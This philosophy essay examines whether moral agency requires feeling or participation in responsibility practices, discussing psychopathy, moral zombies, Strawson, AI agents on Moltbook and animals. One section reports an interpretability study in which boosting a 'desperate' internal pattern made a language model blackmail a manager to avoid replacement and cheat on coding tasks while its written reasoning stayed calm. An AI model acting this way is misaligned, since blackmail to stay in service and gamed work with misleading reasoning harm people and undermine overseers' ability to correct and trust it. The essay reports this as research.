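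Aaltola replied in 2014 that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what someone else is thinking or feeling, as when a nurse works out that a patient must be anxious. Affective empathy is the ability to feel something of it oneself, as when the nurse's own stomach tightens. She relied on research suggesting that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths, in her view, are not, she concluded that moral agency needs affective empathy.

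Later research casts doubt on both pictures of autism. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other, so the difficulty isn't simply a lack of empathy on one side. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues have linked some of the differences in affective empathy to alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own feelings), which many autistic people don't have. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (2022) reports unusual responses to other people's emotional expressions in both groups, which is a problem for a theory that treats them as opposites. Some studies have found more callous and unemotional traits among autistic people than in the general population. But Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism*, a summary of a 2024 review, cautions that these traits are hard to measure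 in autistic people.

So Kennett can't assume that autistic people lack empathy, and Aaltola can't assume that they have one kind of empathy and lack the other. Given Larsen and colleagues' review, Aaltola can't assume much about psychopaths either. Semler adds that even if psychopaths did lack affective empathy, they might be moral agents who behave badly, or their problem might be poor rational self-control.

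A better argument for Kennett's conclusion doesn't depend on any diagnosis. Suppose a nurse promises a dying patient that she will post a letter to the patient's sister, but throws it away. Most people would say that the nurse wronged the patient, even though the patient is dead and the sister never knew about the letter. Nobody feels any distress that the nurse could share. So at least some moral judgements don't require affective empathy when we make them, though someone who had never empathised with anyone might find it harder to learn about promises.

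### Is wrongness partly made of emotion?

Raffaele Rodogno argues for the feeling claim from the meaning of "morally wrong". As a neo-sentimentalist, he thinks, roughly, that calling an action wrong means saying that emotions such as guilt or anger would be fitting responses to it. According to Semler's explanation of the argument, we can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if we have mastered when those emotions are fitting, and we can't fully master that without having them.

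Rodogno compares wrongness with redness. In the example, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can say which apples are red and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But she can't grasp why some colours feel calming, because the calm comes from how they look. Someone who never felt guilt or anger would supposedly have a similar gap in their concept of wrongness.

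Semler has three replies:

- The standard is too strict. A person who can't draw a few of the usual conclusions about red still has the concept.
- The blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and even work out why red might suggest anger, from its association with fire and blood.
- A zombie would use "wrong" exactly as we do, so we shouldn't assume that using it correctly takes feeling.

Rodogno could answer that the blind woman is only learning what other people feel. Someone who has never found anything funny could get very good at predicting laughter, but we might not trust him to say whether a new joke deserves a laugh. Predicting anger is also different from judging that it is fitting, since patients may be furious with a nurse who has done nothing wrong.

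But anger at the missed call is fitting because the woman was relying on the call and the nurse had no excuse. An agent can understand those facts, and recognise similar ones in a new case, without ever having been angry. It is much harder to say what makes a joke deserve a laugh, except that people find it funny. Neo-sentimentalists may be right that wrongness has to do with fitting anger, but it doesn't follow that everyone who judges that something is wrong must be able to get angry.

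### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agency requires feeling, and her argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "wrong". A moral zombie would do everything we do as moral agents, such as giving to charity, betraying friends and apologising, but without feeling any pleasure, pain, guilt or compassion. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such a creature but denies that it would be a moral agent. She thinks today's algorithms behave like moral zombies in some ways and aren't moral agents either.

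Strictly speaking, she requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and says only that moral emotions might be necessary too. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must have some idea of what pain feels like.
2. Something that feels nothing can't value anything. At most, it can have a list of "values" with numbers attached.
3. Something that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
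4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, so it must be sentient.

Véliz thinks an agent must have felt something unpleasant, though not every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. If you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave. She likewise says that if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, only part of an instruction.

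Véliz also says that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "*feel* the pull of reason". This is hard to defend because her zombies behave exactly as we do, so they change course whenever we would. One of them might give up a well-paid job after someone persuaded it that the work was harmful. Véliz therefore has to assume what she set out to show, that the zombie's change of course isn't really a *response to a reason*, however closely it follows the reasons.

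She calls her view of motivation Humean, because David Hume held that beliefs can't move us to act without passions. But Hume described some passions as "calm", such as benevolence and concern for one's own future, and said we know these more by their effects than by how they feel. They show that a passion can motivate us with very little feeling. A Humean can therefore accept that every agent needs desires without accepting that it needs to feel them. That would support the role claim but leave the feeling claim unproved.

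Psychopaths are a difficult case for Véliz, because they feel pleasure and pain but she doubts that they are full moral agents. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She also suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, citing evidence that people who tolerate more pain are more callous. But Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues reviewed research on psychopathy and pain published from 2000 to 2022 and described the findings as varied and inconsistent.

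Her argument about understanding harm is stronger than her argument about motivation. It also holds up against the objection that today's systems are more flexible than the algorithms of 2021. A language model can discuss why a promise matters and change its plan when given a good reason, but it may still lack any understanding of what it is like to lie awake before an operation.

### Semler's case for an agent that feels nothing

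Semler argues against the feeling claim by asking, for each capacity a moral agent needs, whether something without phenomenal consciousness could have it. The table gives the best reason to answer no for each capacity, followed by her reply.

| Capacity | Why it might need feeling | Semler's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting intentionally | Wanting and intending often feel like something. | Beliefs and intentions usually don't. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it. |
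| Having moral concepts | Nobody could have the concept of pain without having felt it. | We already use a concept of *other people's* pain that doesn't involve feeling it. An agent could know that people want pain to stop, and how it affects them. |
| Noticing what matters morally | We often notice suffering by feeling for the sufferer. | An agent could also learn of it from a description, or from the brain activity that goes with pain. |
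| Treating it as a reason and adjusting | Moral reasons seem to pull at us. | We sometimes decide correctly against the stronger feeling, or when our feelings pull equally both ways. |
| Understanding why something is wrong | Grasping a harm takes some experience of being harmed. | People can understand the moral importance of being a refugee without having been one. We also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, with no idea what its suffering is like. |
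| Being motivated | Guilt and satisfaction move us to do right. | Most philosophers deny that people act only for the sake of their own feelings. |

Her answer on motivation is the least convincing as it stands. She points out that if only the prospect of feeling good or bad could move us, everyone would be an egoist. But someone who thinks moral agents must have feelings needn't claim that only this prospect moves us. A father comforts his crying daughter because he feels for her, not to make himself feel better. Feeling could make her distress matter to him without being his goal.

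Semler doesn't need the point about egoism, though, because on her functional account of desire, something without feelings could still want others to be well off. She concedes that such an agent would need something else to supply the motivation that feelings supply in us. She thereby comes close to accepting the role claim for motivation, which is compatible with everything else she says.

Semler's argument about understanding is open to objection. The people in her examples lack particular experiences, such as being a refugee, but they have all felt something, so the examples don't show that an agent that had never felt anything could understand morality. Semler acknowledges that her claim is partly speculative, since nobody knows of a being with moral understanding and no consciousness. But she says her opponents must explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without ever having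 felt it, and how a little experience of feeling bad could help an agent understand morality in general.

The critic has a plausible answer to the demand about pain. A person with toothache can tell that pain is bad from how it feels, without having to notice that she is trying to avoid it. An agent that has never felt anything can observe that animals avoid injuries and that thermostats "avoid" low temperatures, but it would need someone else to tell it that only the first matters for its own sake. It also couldn't reason from its own pain to an octopus's, as we can. It might apply what it was told very well to new cases, and so pass most tests of understanding like Hills's, but its knowledge of why pain matters would still depend on what others had told it.

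It is much harder to show that understanding morality in general requires feeling. It isn't clear how having had a toothache would help anyone see that it is wrong to break a promise to the dead, or to hire the less qualified candidate because he is your nephew. So even if the critic is right about pain, an agent without feelings would have a second-hand grasp of only one part of morality, though a very important one. It could still understand that the woman was relying on its call, and let her down.

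Semler admits that none of this will persuade people who think responsibility itself depends on emotion. Behdadi and Munthe distinguish the argument she is answering, that moral decisions need consciousness, from the argument that praise and blame are pointless without consciousness. Something could be capable of doing wrong even if punishing it made little sense.

### Emotion-like states in machines

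Some roboticists have proposed building the role that emotions play. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, want a robot to learn right and wrong from its own interactions instead of following a list of rules. They represent its emotional state with four numbers: hope (it expects something good), fear (it expects something bad), relief (something bad didn't happen) and frustration (something good didn't happen). Its overall mood, or valence, is then:

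valence = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Suppose a robot has promised to call a woman with information she needs before surgery. It represents its fear that she will go into surgery uninformed as 0.7 and its hope of reaching her as 0.2. Its valence, the total of its positive emotions minus its negative ones, is −0.5. If it reaches her, fear and hope might fall to zero and relief rise to 0.7, making its valence 0.7. A robot designed to raise this number would have something like a motive to call. Similarly, a robot that saw one person hit another could learn from the victim's cry to expect harm from hitting, and step in the next time.

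Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the social version of fear, an expectation of blame or punishment from others. That captures part of shame, but it doesn't explain why guilt can trouble us even when we are certain that nobody will find out. They hope that robots will also adopt the values of the people around them, which a robot would need to do before it had a reason to keep a promise that nobody else remembered. They also say that such robots could *feel* guilt and compassion. Their design uses four numbers and a formula to give a robot states that serve some of the functions of those emotions, but this doesn't show that the robot would feel them.

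Language models seem to have developed states of this kind without anyone designing them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns of internal activity for many emotion concepts. They found these patterns by having the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion and recording what was distinctive about its activity. They then strengthened or weakened some of the patterns to see what the model would do.

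In one test, the model played an office assistant that discovered it was about to be replaced, and that the manager responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail him, while strengthening "calm" made it less likely to. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Sometimes it cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so that reasoning was a poor guide to the state affecting its behaviour.

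These experiments are relevant to the role claim because they show that a model can have internal states that do part of what emotions do in us. Changing those states changes the model's conduct in roughly the way that changing a person's mood might. The experiments don't show that moral judgement needs such states. To test that, researchers would have to weaken the patterns for guilt and compassion, a little like the damage in Koenigs and colleagues' patients, and check whether the model could still find a forgotten promise in a day's messages, judge that it ought to keep it, and make the call. The role claim would look much stronger if the model could no longer do this but its other abilities were intact. If it still could, something other than emotion-like states must have been producing the behaviour.

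We could not learn from any result of this sort whether the model feels anything. Functionalists about consciousness think that a state with the whole role of guilt would be felt guilt. If they are right, zombies, which would function as we do but feel nothing, are impossible. Their opponents think that a system could have a state with that whole role and feel nothing. Even functionalists need not count a pattern that makes a model more likely to cheat as felt desperation, because it has only a small part of the role that desperation has in a human life.

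## Does taking part in moral practices make someone a moral agent?

The woman can't tell what the nurse or the AI agent feels, but she can complain to either and see how they respond. On the practice-focused view, properly taking part in exchanges like this makes something a moral agent.

### Resentment and the demand for good will

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) tried to settle a dispute about blame and determinism (roughly, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything we do). "Optimists" justified blame and punishment by their good effects on behaviour, while "pessimists" replied that nobody deserves blame unless determinism is false. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked how people respond to one another.

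If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson explained this by arguing that reactive attitudes such as resentment rest on a demand that people show us some degree of good will, or at least no ill will or indifference.

We make the same demand on behalf of others, and we make it of ourselves. If the nurse neglects the woman, the woman may resent it, her sister may be indignant for her, and the nurse may feel guilty. Strawson thought these attitudes are connected. He doubted that anyone could resent every slight to himself but never be indignant for anyone else, and called such a person a "moral solipsist".

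We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards people we exempt from blame. We see them as people to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. Strawson wrote that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We may still fear, pity or even love people we see this way, but we don't resent them or feel grateful to them.

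We can take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, though he thought we can't keep it up for long. A ward manager might study why nurses miss calls and redesign the rota, without asking whose fault each missed call was. That doesn't exempt the nurses, because the manager isn't assuming they are unfit for ordinary relationships. Young children fall in between. Parents partly train a child and partly hold him responsible, at first as practice and gradually in earnest.

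Strawson replied to both sides that no theory about determinism could make us give up these attitudes altogether. We can criticise particular ways of blaming people, but he thought the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside it.

### Conversation, self-government and traffic

Behdadi summarises three later accounts of how such a practice works, by Michael McKenna, Manuel Vargas and Maureen Sie.

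McKenna compares holding someone responsible to having a conversation. An action has a meaning because of the good or ill will it shows. Someone responds to that meaning by blaming the agent, and the agent can then account for what it did by offering an excuse or justification, or by admitting the wrong and perhaps apologising. The table shows these stages for the broken promise.

| Stage | Nurse | Three-year-old | Hospital company | Language-model agent |
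| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Missing the call suggests that she didn't care enough about the woman. | Missing it shows nothing about his attitude to her. | It suggests that patients come low among the company's priorities, especially if it keeps happening. | It suggests indifference if the agent noticed the promise and put trivial tasks first. |
| Blame | She understands why the woman is angry. | He can see that a grown-up is cross, but not why. | Its complaints office can find out what went wrong. | It can restate the complaint accurately and find the promise in its records. |
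| Account | She explains that another patient's heart had stopped, or admits that she just went home. | He says sorry because his mother tells him to. | It writes to explain, and may change how staff record promises. | It apologises fluently, perhaps before checking whether the complaint is true. |

Conversation is only an analogy, since people often blame someone without saying so. But it shows why an apology is more than politeness. Strawson said that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that others could properly resent the attitude you showed, and partly to give up that attitude. To forgive is to accept this and let go of the resentment. If the nurse apologises while planning to ignore the next patient too, she is only pretending to do her part.

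McKenna also exempts anyone who can't hold *others* responsible. The three-year-old can do this a little, for example when he protests that his sister has had two turns. The company can complain to a supplier that lets it down. A language model can write a complaint for a customer, but it is less clear whether it ever has a complaint of its own.

Vargas describes a "responsibility system" that helps people govern themselves by moral considerations. Others disapprove of and avoid people who are blamed, and seek the company of people who are praised. This gives people outside reasons to follow norms, and many come to follow the norms for their own sake and enforce them on others. A new nurse may at first phone patients only to avoid being told off. Later she phones because they are waiting, and is annoyed with a colleague who doesn't phone them.

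Sie compares moral life to driving. We mostly follow norms without paying attention, as we do on a familiar road, and start asking who is responsible when something unexpected happens, like a collision. Blame and excuses then work like road markings, since people can learn from them what behavior others will accept. For example, staff may not discuss promised calls until someone misses one, and their argument may then settle whether "I was busy" is a good enough excuse.

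How well an AI agent does depends on which of these models of moral practice we use. An agent that forgets every conversation might complete all of McKenna's stages in a single phone call, but it couldn't internalise a norm over time, as Vargas describes, or remember one of Sie's road markings the next day. An agent with lasting memory, or one whose developers retrain it on complaints, could do better.

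### Trust as well as blame

Calhoun (2024), in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, argues that Strawson's followers have paid too much attention to blame. Strawson wanted to know whether we may hold people responsible if determinism is true, so he naturally concentrated on attitudes like resentment. Calhoun begins instead with ordinary social life, such as sharing a train or using a library, and identifies three sides to being a responsible person:

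- **Accountability:** she is capable of living up to what others may expect of her.
- **Compliance:** she is actually disposed to meet basic expectations, so others can predict that she will.
- **Taking responsibility:** she sometimes takes the initiative to do good things that nobody requires of her.

A nurse usually keeps her promises to patients. She might also offer to ring a patient's worried husband without being asked. An account of moral agency based only on blame would leave out much of this.

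For Calhoun, "responsible person" is a lasting status that we give people by default. We sit down among fellow passengers without first looking for evidence that they are responsible. We show our trust mostly by refraining from things like checking up on people, installing cameras or insisting on contracts, which is why doing them can be insulting.

By this standard, hospital staff who check every decision their AI agent makes aren't treating it as a responsible person, however politely they talk to it. Checking may be sensible, since the default makes sense for humans because we know a lot about how people usually behave, and we know much less about a new kind of agent. Withholding the default also leaves open whether the agent deserves the status of a responsible person.

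Two commentators in the same book challenge Calhoun on different points. Gunnar Björnsson doubts that we expect people to go beyond what morality requires, because he thinks morality already requires us to do some good when we can. Jules Holroyd argues that Calhoun's account is too idealised, because our practices of holding people responsible also contribute to oppression. If Holroyd is right, a community can be wrong about whom it trusts or blames, a possibility that some Strawsonians seem to rule out.

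### Does being held responsible come first?

Strawsonians often say that our practices of holding people responsible fix the facts about who is responsible. This reverses the seemingly natural view that we should hold someone responsible because they *are* responsible. According to De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, many critics think this "reversal" has an unwelcome consequence. The obvious worry is that a community could never blame the wrong person.

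Suppose some villagers blame a woman for a hailstorm. Their blame doesn't make her responsible for it. A Strawsonian can reply that the villagers' own standard is to blame people only for things they did, and that they applied this standard using a false belief about the weather.

*Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* (Smith and Vickers, 2021) gives a more difficult example. Someone with a severe but invisible developmental disability harms you. You resent it until you learn about the disability, and then you would conclude that your resentment was a mistake from the start, not that the person stopped being responsible when you found out. Conversely, if everyone on a ward forgives a charming surgeon for every promise he breaks, he is still responsible for breaking them.

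So the plausible version of the reversal is about the standards for blame rather than whom people actually blame. But those standards can be wrong too. Some societies have punished whole families for one member's crime, yet that didn't make a daughter responsible for her father's theft. A Strawsonian can criticise this standard from within the practice, since the daughter showed nobody ill will. This criticism works only if concern with good and ill will is more basic than a community's local rules.

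There is a good case that Strawson never held the radical version, on which blaming someone makes them responsible. He thought we take the objective attitude towards someone with a severe mental disorder because we see them as incapable of ordinary relationships, and that young children are "not yet truly capable" of being objects of the full range of moral attitudes. In a footnote, he compared the practice of holding people responsible to induction, our habit of forming beliefs about the future from past experience. We can't justify induction from outside either, but that doesn't mean our beliefs about the future make it happen.

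On this reading, the reactive attitudes explain what we mean by responsibility but don't settle who has it. Some passages sound more radical, because Strawson often describes how we see exempt people rather than what they are like. The most defensible view is probably that responsibility and the practice of blame depend on each other. We might have no concept of moral responsibility if nobody ever blamed anyone, but it is still a mistake to blame someone who isn't responsible. Similarly, offside wouldn't exist without football, but a referee can still be wrong about whether a player was offside.

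### Capacities by the back door

The possibility of mistakes raises the main objection to the practice-focused view. If blaming the three-year-old is a mistake because he can't understand what he did, his lack of understanding seems to be the real reason he isn't a moral agent. His inability to take part in the practice would only be a result of it. The practice-focused view would then still depend on the internal conditions it was supposed to replace.

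Practice-focused philosophers reply that participants need only the capacities that the practice requires. Behdadi's list of these capacities is shorter than many traditional ones. It includes recognising norms and responding intelligibly when others react, but not conscious moral reflection or even language. For example, if someone shoves you in a cafeteria queue, you can demand an explanation by saying "ouch" and looking cross, and they can excuse themselves by looking surprised and raising their open hands. Behdadi adds that humans often make moral judgements automatically, and that the reasons we give afterwards often aren't what moved us.

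Smith and Vickers give another version of the reply, which they take from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. On this account, someone needs the capacities that are ordinary among members of the actual moral community. If humans had a very different emotional make-up, we would expect different things of each other and have a different system of responsibility.

The standard for moral agency can't depend only on numbers. Smith and Vickers imagine that 55% of the world's population is three or younger, and say that we still shouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. They are surely right, but then the standard comes from ordinary members of the community, and we need some other way to decide who those members are. Smith and Vickers start from humans like us and say that every full member must have the core capacities to have reactive attitudes, to understand other people's reactive attitudes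 as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them.

The reply partly succeeds. It gives a reason for requiring some capacities and not others, which a bare list of mental abilities doesn't. But the difference between the nurse and the three-year-old is still a difference in capacities. And if the nurse moved to a lighthouse and never spoke to anyone again, she would still be a moral agent. She could do wrong by letting a ship run aground because she was too lazy to light the lamp. So *actual* participation doesn't seem necessary. The practice-focused view still offers a way to work out which capacities matter, by asking what someone would need in order to take part.

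### Two opposite answers about robots

Two papers from 2021 reach opposite conclusions about whether taking part in moral practices makes a machine a moral agent. Both use Strawson's approach, examining how we already hold people responsible and whether a machine could meet the same standards.

Gogoshin thinks the standards are low enough for some robots to meet. The argument goes roughly as follows:

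1. We usually can't see why people act as they do. We tend to ask for reasons only after wrongdoing, so a man who helps a stranger to impress his friends gets the same praise as one who cares.
2. Blame and praise mainly give people reasons to avoid blame and seek praise, which aren't moral reasons.
3. So our practices pick out, and help to produce, agents that behave well, whatever their reasons.
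4. A robot that could reliably follow moral rules would meet this standard, so it would be a morally responsible agent.

Gogoshin supports the claim about blame with the example of a broken promise. A man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment may make him more reliable next time. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend hadn't minded, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong.

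Gogoshin doesn't claim that such a robot would be morally autonomous, and leaves it to others to establish whether anyone can build one. Gogoshin also discusses the objection that a robot can't feel guilt or receive forgiveness, so that blaming it would leave a "blame vacuum". One reply is that someone can be blameworthy even if there would be no point in actively blaming them. Another is that some people we already include, such as those struggling with addiction, may also be unable to give their victims a satisfying response. (Gogoshin wants institutions to help in both cases.)

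The argument's weak step is inferring what we are looking for from what we can see. A teacher marking an exam sees only the answers, but she is trying to find out what the pupil knows, so she will change the mark if she discovers that he copied. Similarly, the woman will stop resenting the nurse if she learns about the other patient's heart, even though her call was still missed. Gogoshin agrees that we value good motives but thinks that our practices can't reliably pick them out. That would show that we apply a high standard unreliably, not that we apply a low one.

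The argument also has an awkward result, because Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. If so, a nurse who had been callous for twenty years might not be responsible for her latest broken promise, while a robot that had never broken a promise would be a responsible agent. Yet most people would blame the nurse more because of her history.

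Smith and Vickers think that moral responsibility requires much more than good behaviour. They distinguish "weak" AI, which may act exactly like a human but has no inner life or will, from "strong" AI, which has both. In their view, an AI is morally responsible only if people are disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, such as resentment, and it also has the core capacities. Weak AI never has these capacities, so even if it replied convincingly to your anger, resenting it would be like blaming a coffee table for hurting your knee. They think strong AI with the right emotions could be responsible, because being made of code doesn't matter morally.

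They recognise that we might be unable to tell an excellent mimic from a real moral agent. They propose following researchers who study octopuses, and attributing human-like capacities to an AI only if nothing else explains its behaviour. This would be a very strict test for a language model, since imitation can explain almost anything it says about guilt or resentment. Evidence about its internal states, or about what it does when nobody is asking it to apologise, would be more useful.

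The two papers' most basic disagreement is about what we look for when we hold someone responsible. Gogoshin thinks we look for reliably good behaviour, while Smith and Vickers think we look for good or ill will. Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand supports Smith and Vickers, because we respond differently to the same injury depending on the attitude behind it.

But Smith and Vickers also need the premise that only something with an inner life can have a will of this kind. Their definitions exclude an AI that has no feelings but treats people's interests as important, keeps doing so under pressure, and changes its plans for their sake. On a functional account of desire, such an agent could show good will or fail to. Smith and Vickers would reply that reactive attitudes consist partly of emotions. Strawson included guilt and remorse among these attitudes, but he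 denied that blaming someone, or accepting blame, always involves "indignant boilings or remorseful pangs". So one can accept his account of blame without agreeing that AI must feel something to be responsible.

### AI agents that object to one another

Moltbook, a social network launched in late January 2026, resembles Reddit but lets only AI agents post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that mainly work elsewhere, as personal or coding assistants, and also use Moltbook. The site's homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents.

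Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs that these agents regulate one another. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. Using a list of words such as "run", "must" and "how to", they classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act. They then searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Most comments were neutral, but warnings were more common under posts that contained instructions. Insults were rare under both kinds of post.

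This shows only that certain words often occur together. "Use" and "do" were on the list, so a harmless post could count as an instruction, and a comment could contain "risky" without objecting to anything. Posts with instructions may also be more likely to be about software, where talk of safety is common. Manik and Wang acknowledge that keywords can miss sarcasm and context, and that they don't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

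*MoltNet* (2026) studied norms in Moltbook's communities ("submolts"). A language model classified 130 of 189 communities as having at least one clear norm, meaning a recognisable pattern in their posts. The study also examined communities with other interests that were invaded by posts containing protocol commands such as "mint". At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 invaded communities that discussed the protocol (70%), and in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed it without having been invaded (50%).

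The complaints from communities that weren't invaded are more interesting because they look a little like indignation on behalf of others. But one complaint was enough for a community to count, and with so few communities, the difference between 70% and 50% could be chance. The agents may also be imitating human arguments about spam, and some are linked to human operators who may have told them what to care about.

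In McKenna's terms, these studies give some evidence that AI agents can produce the words of blame. They give much less evidence about the next stage, the accused agent's response. Manik and Wang sorted comments into endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity and "other", so they would have counted an apology as "other", along with small talk. An agent that said sorry might also have posted the same dangerous instructions an hour later. To show that agents hold one another responsible, researchers would have to follow individual disputes and find out whether the accused agent addressed the complaint, whether the other agents accepted its answer, and what each of them did next time.

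### What would go beyond imitation?

Imitation doesn't rule out participation, because children learn to apologise by copying adults. The question is what an agent can do beyond producing the usual words at the usual moment. Here are some ways to test this with the hospital's agent:

- **Make a false complaint.** Suppose the woman is angry that it didn't ring on Tuesday, when it had promised to ring on Wednesday. A participant would check, and politely say so. An agent that apologises for everything isn't responding to the complaint at all.
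- **Offer it a false excuse.** If a manager suggests blaming a phone fault that never happened, a participant would refuse, because an excuse is supposed to tell the woman something true about why it didn't ring.
- **See what it learns.** After a justified complaint about a missed call, it should be more careful about other promises too, such as one to send a letter, and not only when it expects someone to check.
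- **Let someone else break a promise.** If a colleague forgets another patient, it should object without anyone telling it to, and drop the objection when it hears a good excuse.
- **Apply its complaints to itself.** If it criticises another agent for ignoring patients, it should recognise the same fault in its own conduct.

These tests cover the demands we make of others on someone else's behalf and the demands we make of ourselves, which are most of what Strawson thought belonged together. They leave out resentment on one's own behalf, which is the hardest to test in an AI. We could insult the AI and see whether it objects, but that would show little unless we knew it had interests that an insult could harm. Even in humans, this kind of resentment may matter less to moral agency than the rest. A nurse who never resented anything people did to her, but felt indignant when they neglected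 her patients and guilty when she neglected them herself, would clearly be a moral agent.

An agent could fail one of these tests without being exempt. Many people apologise too readily, make up excuses, or criticise others for things they do themselves, and we blame them for it. Exemption should depend on whether the agent *can* respond in these ways across a range of unfamiliar disputes, and whether its response depends on who promised what and why they broke the promise. If it can, saying that it merely imitates us will no longer explain much. Smith and Vickers could still deny that it has a will, but they would have to base this on what it feels, because it would be doing everything else that the practice requires of us.

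## Are dogs and other animals moral agents?

Dogs are almost the opposite of the hospital's language-model agent. Hardly anyone doubts that a dog can feel pain, fear and affection, but a dog can't explain why it bit someone. Some animals seem to be good candidates for moral agency if it depends on feeling or on getting along with others by shared rules, but not if it depends on thinking about one's reasons.

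### Acting for moral reasons without being responsible

In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) argues that an animal could act for moral reasons without being a moral agent. He uses the case of Eleanor, an elephant who led her family and who was dying and couldn't stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, carefully helped her up and tried to get her to walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried in vain to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell.

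Rowlands holds that moral agents are responsible for their motives and actions. He adds a new category, the "moral subject", for anything that is at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations. The three-year-old who brings a crying friend a toy is probably a moral subject. Rowlands thinks Grace could be one too, but he leaves it to scientists to find out what motivated her.

Grace presumably can't think "suffering is bad", so Rowlands looks for the moral content in her emotions. Suppose Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him. His indignation is fitting only if Jones was wrong to snub him, even if Smith never puts that into words. Rowlands calls an emotion "morally laden" if some moral claim must be true for the emotion to be fitting. Grace's distress would be fitting only if Eleanor's suffering was bad, so it could be a moral motive even though Grace can't make that judgement.

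Followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, deny this. People can notice that they are inclined to do something and ask whether they should, but Grace can't step back from her compassion like that, so she can't control it. Moral motives are supposed to be ones that we ought to follow or resist, and it seems pointless to say that Grace ought to follow or resist a motive she can't control.

In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) reports Rowlands's reply that this appeal to control leads to a regress. If Grace is at the mercy of her compassion, a person who examines her own compassion might equally be at the mercy of the thoughts she examines it with, and adding thoughts about those thoughts wouldn't help. Reflection isn't always desirable either. In the interview *Animal Morality*, Rowlands compares animals to someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child, where stopping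 to think first might even be wrong.

Rowlands still thinks responsibility requires understanding what one is doing and how to evaluate it. He says animals have so little of this understanding that we shouldn't call them moral agents, and he doesn't want to revive the medieval practice of putting them on trial.

Delon doubts that the middle category is stable. On Arpaly's account, Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for responding to what makes helping Jim right. If Grace responded in the same way to what made helping Eleanor right, she seems to deserve praise too. So either some animals are responsible, or "acting for moral reasons" means less for them than for Huck. Arpaly herself denies that a dog can respond to moral reasons, because its mind can't keep track of things like respect for persons.

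*In praise of animals* takes the first option. It holds that an action is praiseworthy if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons it is right, so a cat called Scarlett did something praiseworthy when she rescued her kittens from a fire. This doesn't settle whether anyone should praise her.

In a master's thesis, *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring (2014) objects that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy. Autonomy is an ideal some humans can aim at, but responsibility doesn't depend on it. This seems right, since few nurses have examined their principles either. Ring also thinks Rowlands claims too much for his moral subjects, because they respond *to* moral reasons but don't act *for* them. For example, a baby who cries because another baby is crying responds to the other's distress but isn't trying to do anything about it.

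According to Ring, animals that act for moral reasons do so as part of social practices with norms about harming others and sharing resources. It therefore matters whether any animals have such norms, and Rowlands's conceptual arguments can't establish that. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a sympathetic review, Pierce remarks that animals are "oddly absent" from Rowlands's book.

### Behdadi's argument from play

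Behdadi looks for these norms in the social play of canids, the family that includes dogs, wolves and coyotes. The main argument is short:

1. Something is a moral agent if it participates in a moral responsibility practice.
2. Canids participate in such practices.
3. So canids are moral agents.

Much of the evidence for the second premise resembles the story of two dogs, Jethro and Zeke. Jethro would sometimes bite Zeke too hard while they were playing, and the game would stop. Jethro would then do a play bow, crouching on his front legs with his rump in the air, and they would start again. Behdadi interprets Zeke's reaction as a request for Jethro to account for the bite, and Jethro's bow as a reply that he didn't mean it.

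The table shows how canine behaviour might match the parts of a human practice.

| Behaviour | Possible counterpart | Where the match is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping play and cocking the head after a hard bite | Asking for an explanation | An animal might do the same after any surprise. |
| Bowing after biting too hard | An excuse or apology | A bow also invites play, so it might only mean "let's carry on". |
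| Self-handicapping, such as biting gently or rolling over | Following a norm of fairness | Restraint keeps an enjoyable game going, and rolling over can be a way to dodge an attack. |
| Role reversal, when a dominant animal takes the weaker part | Fairness, or trust that the other will keep to the rules | The animal may just enjoy variety. |
| Avoiding or chasing off cheats, who invite play and then attack | Blame | Avoiding an animal that hurts you takes no idea that it did wrong. |
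| Treating the young mildly | Exemption | A puppy may simply be less of a threat. |
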